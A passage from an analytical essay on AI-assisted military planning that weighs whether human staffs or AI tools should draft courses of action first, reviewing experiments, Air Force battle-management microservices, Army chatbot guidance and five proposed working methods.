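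The pattern fits the range of military planning quite well. A battalion with 96 minutes to write its options is closer to the first situation, and a theater staff with months is closer to the second. But the experiment measured the quality of essays, not the variety in a set of options. Early access could give a rushed battalion a better plan but fewer real alternatives to it.

The radiologists who judged first took no longer per image than the others (a median of 139 seconds against 152). That is encouraging for hospitals, but it won't carry over to a staff that needs half an hour or more to draft each option.

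### Writing as a way to understand the problem

Another argument for having people write options is that a staff comes to understand its problem by writing. This would hold even if a tool produced three excellent and very different options. To draft an option for repairing Bridge 4, a planner has to find out how long the work takes, what the engineers need and who will protect them. The planner may also consider and discard two other ideas. When the enemy does something unexpected at 03:00, that person already knows why the plan looks as it does and why the alternatives failed.

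Wilcox and Pfaff quote General Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable" and infer that taking people out of important parts of planning will reduce its benefits. Wilcox and Metcalf also stress that an officer has to brief the plan and answer for the result, so an officer who no longer understands the plan should put the tool aside until they do.

In Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox worry that, over the long term, officers who only edit a machine's work will lose the practice that makes them good editors. They recall a division operations officer who said that a short-handed or inexperienced staff often finds it easier "to edit than create", and they accept that improving a machine's 70 percent solution takes some creativity. They cite a survey of 319 office workers that linked generative AI to a shift from gathering information to checking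 it, and from solving problems to incorporating the machine's answers. The survey records how people's work changed but does not show that their judgment got worse.

The experiments offer only limited support for the argument. Qin and colleagues' participants felt more strongly that their ideas were their own when they had written some before using the model. One person who had the model from the start said that its speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". But people can feel that a plan is theirs and still misunderstand it. Maier and colleagues' results are more suggestive, because people who had to answer a model's questions developed their ideas much further than people who received a rewrite. This suggests that the effort people put in matters, and a tool can either require that effort or remove it.

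Officers can also learn a problem without writing the options, through war games, rehearsals and arguments about somebody else's draft. In most headquarters they have to, because a few people in the plans cell write the options and everyone else receives them. Denzel's planners in Japan seem to have understood their command better after watching a series of machine-written schemes fail, none of which they had written themselves. They were experienced, though, and Denzel thinks that using AI well should make staffs slow down. A staff that adopts a generator to save time may not study the failed schemes long enough to learn what those planners did.

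A fairly simple trial could test the argument. Two staffs would carry out the same plan in a simulation. One would have written it, and the other would have received it from a machine and studied it for as long as the first staff spent writing. Halfway through, the organizers would destroy a bridge or reveal a second enemy battalion. Judges who didn't know which staff was which would then grade the new orders and record how long each staff took to produce them. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with a COA generator. If the second staff adapted just as well, understanding the plan would be a much weaker reason to insist that people write the first draft.

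## What sets the order in practice

A headquarters can make a rule about whether planners write their own options before seeing a tool's. Without a rule, the order depends on how much time the staff has, how the software gets its data and what the screen shows by default.

A tool can end up going first simply because it is fast, even if nobody decided that it should. If a brigade's planners and its tool both start at 18:00 and the tool's output goes straight to the planners' screens, they will see three machine-generated options before any of them has finished a sketch.

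Official speed goals also favor starting with the machine's options. The Army Research Laboratory says COA-GPT could compress planning "from days or hours to seconds". Army leaders want AI to enable human decisions at machine speed, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Nobody can write a course of action in seconds, so a staff that took either goal literally would have no time to write its own options first.

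Data connections affect when a tool can start generating plans. An ordinary chatbot has only the mission details that someone types or uploads, so a planner has to describe the river, the bridges and the enemy before asking for a plan. Writing this description takes time but makes the planner work through the problem. Agent Network, which is designed to scan military systems continuously, could have options ready before the staff has finished reading its orders.

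Planners increasingly have access to both kinds of tool. Chatbots are available on GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, describes as the department's official AI platform (2026). Richards and Arrington report that the department added ChatGPT Mil in August 2026, partly for document-heavy planning work. NATO announced the same month that its version of the Maven Smart System was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). A chief of staff can hold back one shared system's output for two hours, but stopping six officers from each asking a chatbot would be much harder.

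The interface can also determine whether the planner or the machine goes first. A chatbot opens with an empty text box, so the planner has to start. A planning system can instead open with a list of finished options. The fictional DELPHI system in Wilcox and Metcalf's article goes further and marks strike orders as "pre-drafted" and air defenses as "pre-allocated". The officer can still refuse, but has to start by rejecting a plan rather than writing one. A designer could change this default, without better AI, by showing a blank map and hiding the machine's options until the planner has drawn something on it.

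### Thirteen steps, each with its own software

The Air Force has a framework for deciding where software enters a commander's work, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. Developed in 2022, it divides command and control into 52 "subfunctions", each consisting of a particular decision and the information it requires. The subfunctions fall into four areas, and COA generation is among the 13 in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

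Planning is a separate area with its own model, which had 12 subfunctions according to the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024). The 13 steps therefore cover decisions during an operation, not the planning before it.

The DASH trials covered three of the 13 steps, each of which feeds the next: "perceive actionable entity" (deciding whether an object should become a target), "match effectors" (choosing the weapon) and "generate battle courses of action".

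The Air Force hopes to have a microservice, a small program that does one job and passes on the result, for each of the 13 steps. Either a person or the software could write the first draft at each step, so there are 8,192 (2^13) possible arrangements, and an official could describe almost any of them as human-machine teaming.

The software at one step can restrict the options at the next. According to a contract notice on BidNet Direct, "match effectors" involves considering which units or weapons could achieve an effect and ranking them. Suppose the target is a radar and the software passes on its top three choices: a bomber, a ship's missile and a jamming aircraft. A battle manager then writes three courses of action (COAs) by hand, one for each. At the COA step the person writes first, and a tool that checks the plans would run afterward. But the software has already chosen the main weapon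 in every plan, and if it ranked a cyberattack fourth, the battle manager may never consider one.

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop that the services would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent" to the user, meaning that users would mostly not notice them. Zall expects the services to provide a rich set of options that counterbalances human biases. They may well do so when a battle manager would otherwise send the same familiar aircraft every time. But users who don't know that software has shortened a list have little reason to ask what it removed.

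In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Brown writes that microservices will analyze data and make recommendations, while people make the final decisions that require moral judgment or an understanding of context. This division doesn't settle whether people or software draft options first. Because the model specifies what information each decision needs, engineers could require a saved human option as an input for COA generation, but neither account mentions such a requirement.

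### What official guidance says

Army guidance on chatbots also does not specify the order. Pharathikoune (2025) advises units on two government tools in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, written on behalf of the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The article describes CamoGPT mainly as an aid to maintenance and supply, and NIPRGPT as a program that analyzes and writes text. It tells units to always have a subject matter expert review the answers.

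Pharathikoune lists analyzing and comparing "proposed courses of action" among the uses of NIPRGPT. In that use, the tool comes in after the courses of action have been proposed. The sample prompts suggest a different order. In one, the user tells the tool to develop a route plan for a battalion advancing through mountains to find the enemy. In another, the user asks it to analyze social media and recommend "potential courses of action". A planner who copied either prompt would receive the tool's draft before writing anything. The requirement for expert review applies in both cases, so it doesn't determine the order.

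No newer US or allied doctrine appears to tell staffs whether to write their own options first. In November 2026, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat complained that most defense doctrine still treats AI as a way to accelerate planning and assumes that the commander's judgment will stay the same. They want military academies to teach three practices:

- "narrative audits", which turn a commander's reasoning into a record that others can examine
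- red-teaming, which gets officers into the habit of challenging the machine
- command records that log possible bias, with a way to keep working if the computers fail

These practices could improve how officers handle machine advice. But the records, like decision logs, would show the order of work only if they included viewing times.

### Five proposals

Without doctrine to follow, officers and teachers have proposed their own ways of working. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to spend time thinking about a problem before "running it by" generative AI. They offer this as a principle and reject step-by-step rules and checklists as unhelpful while the technology is changing so fast. This is a good objection to rules about a particular model's weaknesses, but a rule about order, such as drawing up one option before opening the tool, wouldn't need rewriting for every new model.

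Planners can also think first without writing anything down. A planner could think about the river for ten minutes, then ask the tool for three options and work from those. That would follow the principle, but the tool would still have produced options before the planners did. Something similar may have happened in the War College's July game, where Donovan's output misled the team even though members had to wait before using the tool. One game proves little, but a waiting period may not help much if nobody has to produce anything during it.

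Chapa and Cantu worry about nearly the opposite, that planners will neglect the tool. They would require checkpoints at stages such as initial mission analysis, COA comparison and risk assessment. They also recommend prompt templates that help planners evaluate their own work, and comparisons between human and AI analysis in every phase. If planners finish their options before comparing them, a checkpoint at COA comparison runs the tool after the options are written. But a checkpoint at initial mission analysis can show planners machine-written text before they have any options.

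Luke Herrington, who teaches at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, proposes building the order into the prompt. His template in RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (2026) has the user describe the task and its context, then complete the phrase "Here's what I think" with a starting idea. The model must then restate the idea, ask a set number of questions about it, and wait until the user has answered them all before writing the final product.

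At the river, a planner might enter a plan to send infantry over Bridge 3 at 02:00 and seize Bridge 2 from behind. The model might return a question about how long the infantry could hold Bridge 2 before the tanks arrived. For that option, the tool works after the planner does. If the planner also asks for alternatives, which the template allows, the tool works alongside the planner, on call.

Herrington's main military argument is that an enemy could predict the plan by giving a similar model similar inputs. The enemy would have to guess the mission and the available forces, which is difficult. Still, separate GPT-4o sessions produced similar product ideas, which makes the worry plausible. The car-sensor experiment gives some indirect support for a template that makes the model ask questions.

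*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) concentrates on the process around the model. It describes a student group at the Army's staff college that had no intelligence officer and had to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The group gave Anthropic's Claude the exercise documents, templates for five staff products, and instructions to cite its sources and to ask when information was missing. Students then entered 40 reports of new events. Claude updated its assessment after each report and produced a summary for the students to dispute after about every ten.

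The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's bridging equipment on one approach, but they let Claude continue with its own assessment so that they would have a contrary view. By the end, Claude put the probability of one enemy plan at 60 to 65 percent, and that of the plan suggested by the bridging equipment at 30 to 35 percent. The article doesn't report which plan the enemy was following, so it is unclear whose judgment was better. The students also didn't use Claude to write friendly courses of action.

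The group's next prototype would cover all of planning. An agent acting as chief of staff receives the commander's guidance and assigns work to eight specialist agents, one of which handles COA development. Its instructions are strict about the order in which the agents work. Intelligence must come before maneuver, for example, and the supply agent must always check feasibility. No published instruction requires the chief of staff agent to get an option from a person first. Adding one should be easy, since another of the group's files already requires Claude to ask the user for any of six pieces of information that are missing before it plans intelligence collection.

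In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), two Finnish Border Guard officers, propose adding AI agents to the planning team as members, with four people and two agents or three of each. They would also have AI continuously generate enemy courses of action, including improbable ones, and help the team's leader choose a planning method. They cite research on emergency response in which teams of people and AI shared a better picture of the situation than all-human teams, although their members felt that they shared less understanding.

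Liikola and Blomvall are interested in surprise, and they use Crimea in 2014 as an example. Russian troops without insignia seized the parliament, and more than two weeks later Western media were still calling them separatists. Liikola and Blomvall suggest that AI agents might have recognized the danger beforehand. That is possible but easy to say in hindsight, and agents trained mostly on accounts of earlier wars might have missed the danger too.

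Setting a ratio of people to AI agents on a planning team does little to limit the agents' share of the options. If each person writes one option and each agent writes five, a team of four people and two agents produces four human options and 10 machine options. A team of three people and three agents produces three human options and 15 machine options.

| Proposal | Placement at COA development | Cost in time | Tests so far | How a hurried staff could comply without writing a real option |
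|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think before consulting the tool | After if the planner writes an option, before if not | However long the planner thinks | None of the principle itself | Claim to have thought about it |
| Required checkpoints | After if planners compare finished options with the tool's | Prompting, reading and comparing at each checkpoint | None, since the Marine students chose when to use the tool | Attach the tool's output and carry on |
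| "Here's What I Think" prompt | After for the user's idea, alongside on call for alternatives | Writing an idea and answering questions | Informal use by Herrington, including to draft the template | Enter "I don't know" or something vague |
| Process-based approach | Not applicable in the test, but before in the prototype if planners read its options first | Building the files, then debating the output | One student group judging enemy plans, with no comparison group | Accept the output without debate |
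| Agents in planners' seats | Alongside, on call | Unknown | None | Let the agents write everything |

### Complying on paper

None of the five proposals includes an estimate of how many minutes it would take. A battalion with 96 minutes for COA development might have time for Herrington's template. If writing an idea takes five minutes and answering each of five questions takes two, the total would be 15 minutes, or about 16 percent of the time available. Those figures are guesses, and a difficult question about fuel or bridge repairs could take much longer to answer.

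Herrington admits that an empty entry defeats the template's purpose unless the user then thinks seriously when answering the model's questions. Herrington suggests this might work for a busy officer but probably not for a lazy one. The template is also voluntary, so anyone in a hurry can delete the line that makes the model wait. A headquarters could prevent this by building the requirement into its software. Herrington mentions agents with such rules but expects most users don't yet know enough to make them.

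Software can't easily check whether the text an officer enters in a box is the officer's own idea. An officer could ask one chatbot for an idea and enter it in another as "what I think". Checkpoints have the same weakness, because a team could have the tool write the team's analysis and then compare it with the tool's recommendations. A commander could make this harder by asking the planner to redraw the option on a blank map and explain why the force crosses where it does. A planner who had copied the idea could still pass, but would have to study it first.

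A more common problem may be an entry written in good faith but too vague to be a course of action, such as "Attack across the river." The plan to seize Bridge 2 from behind fits into one sentence, including units and times, so a rule could require that much detail even from a rushed staff. Planners could still write one serious sentence and two fillers. Requiring a different crossing in each sentence would rule out near-copies, but planners could still include a crossing they expect to fail.
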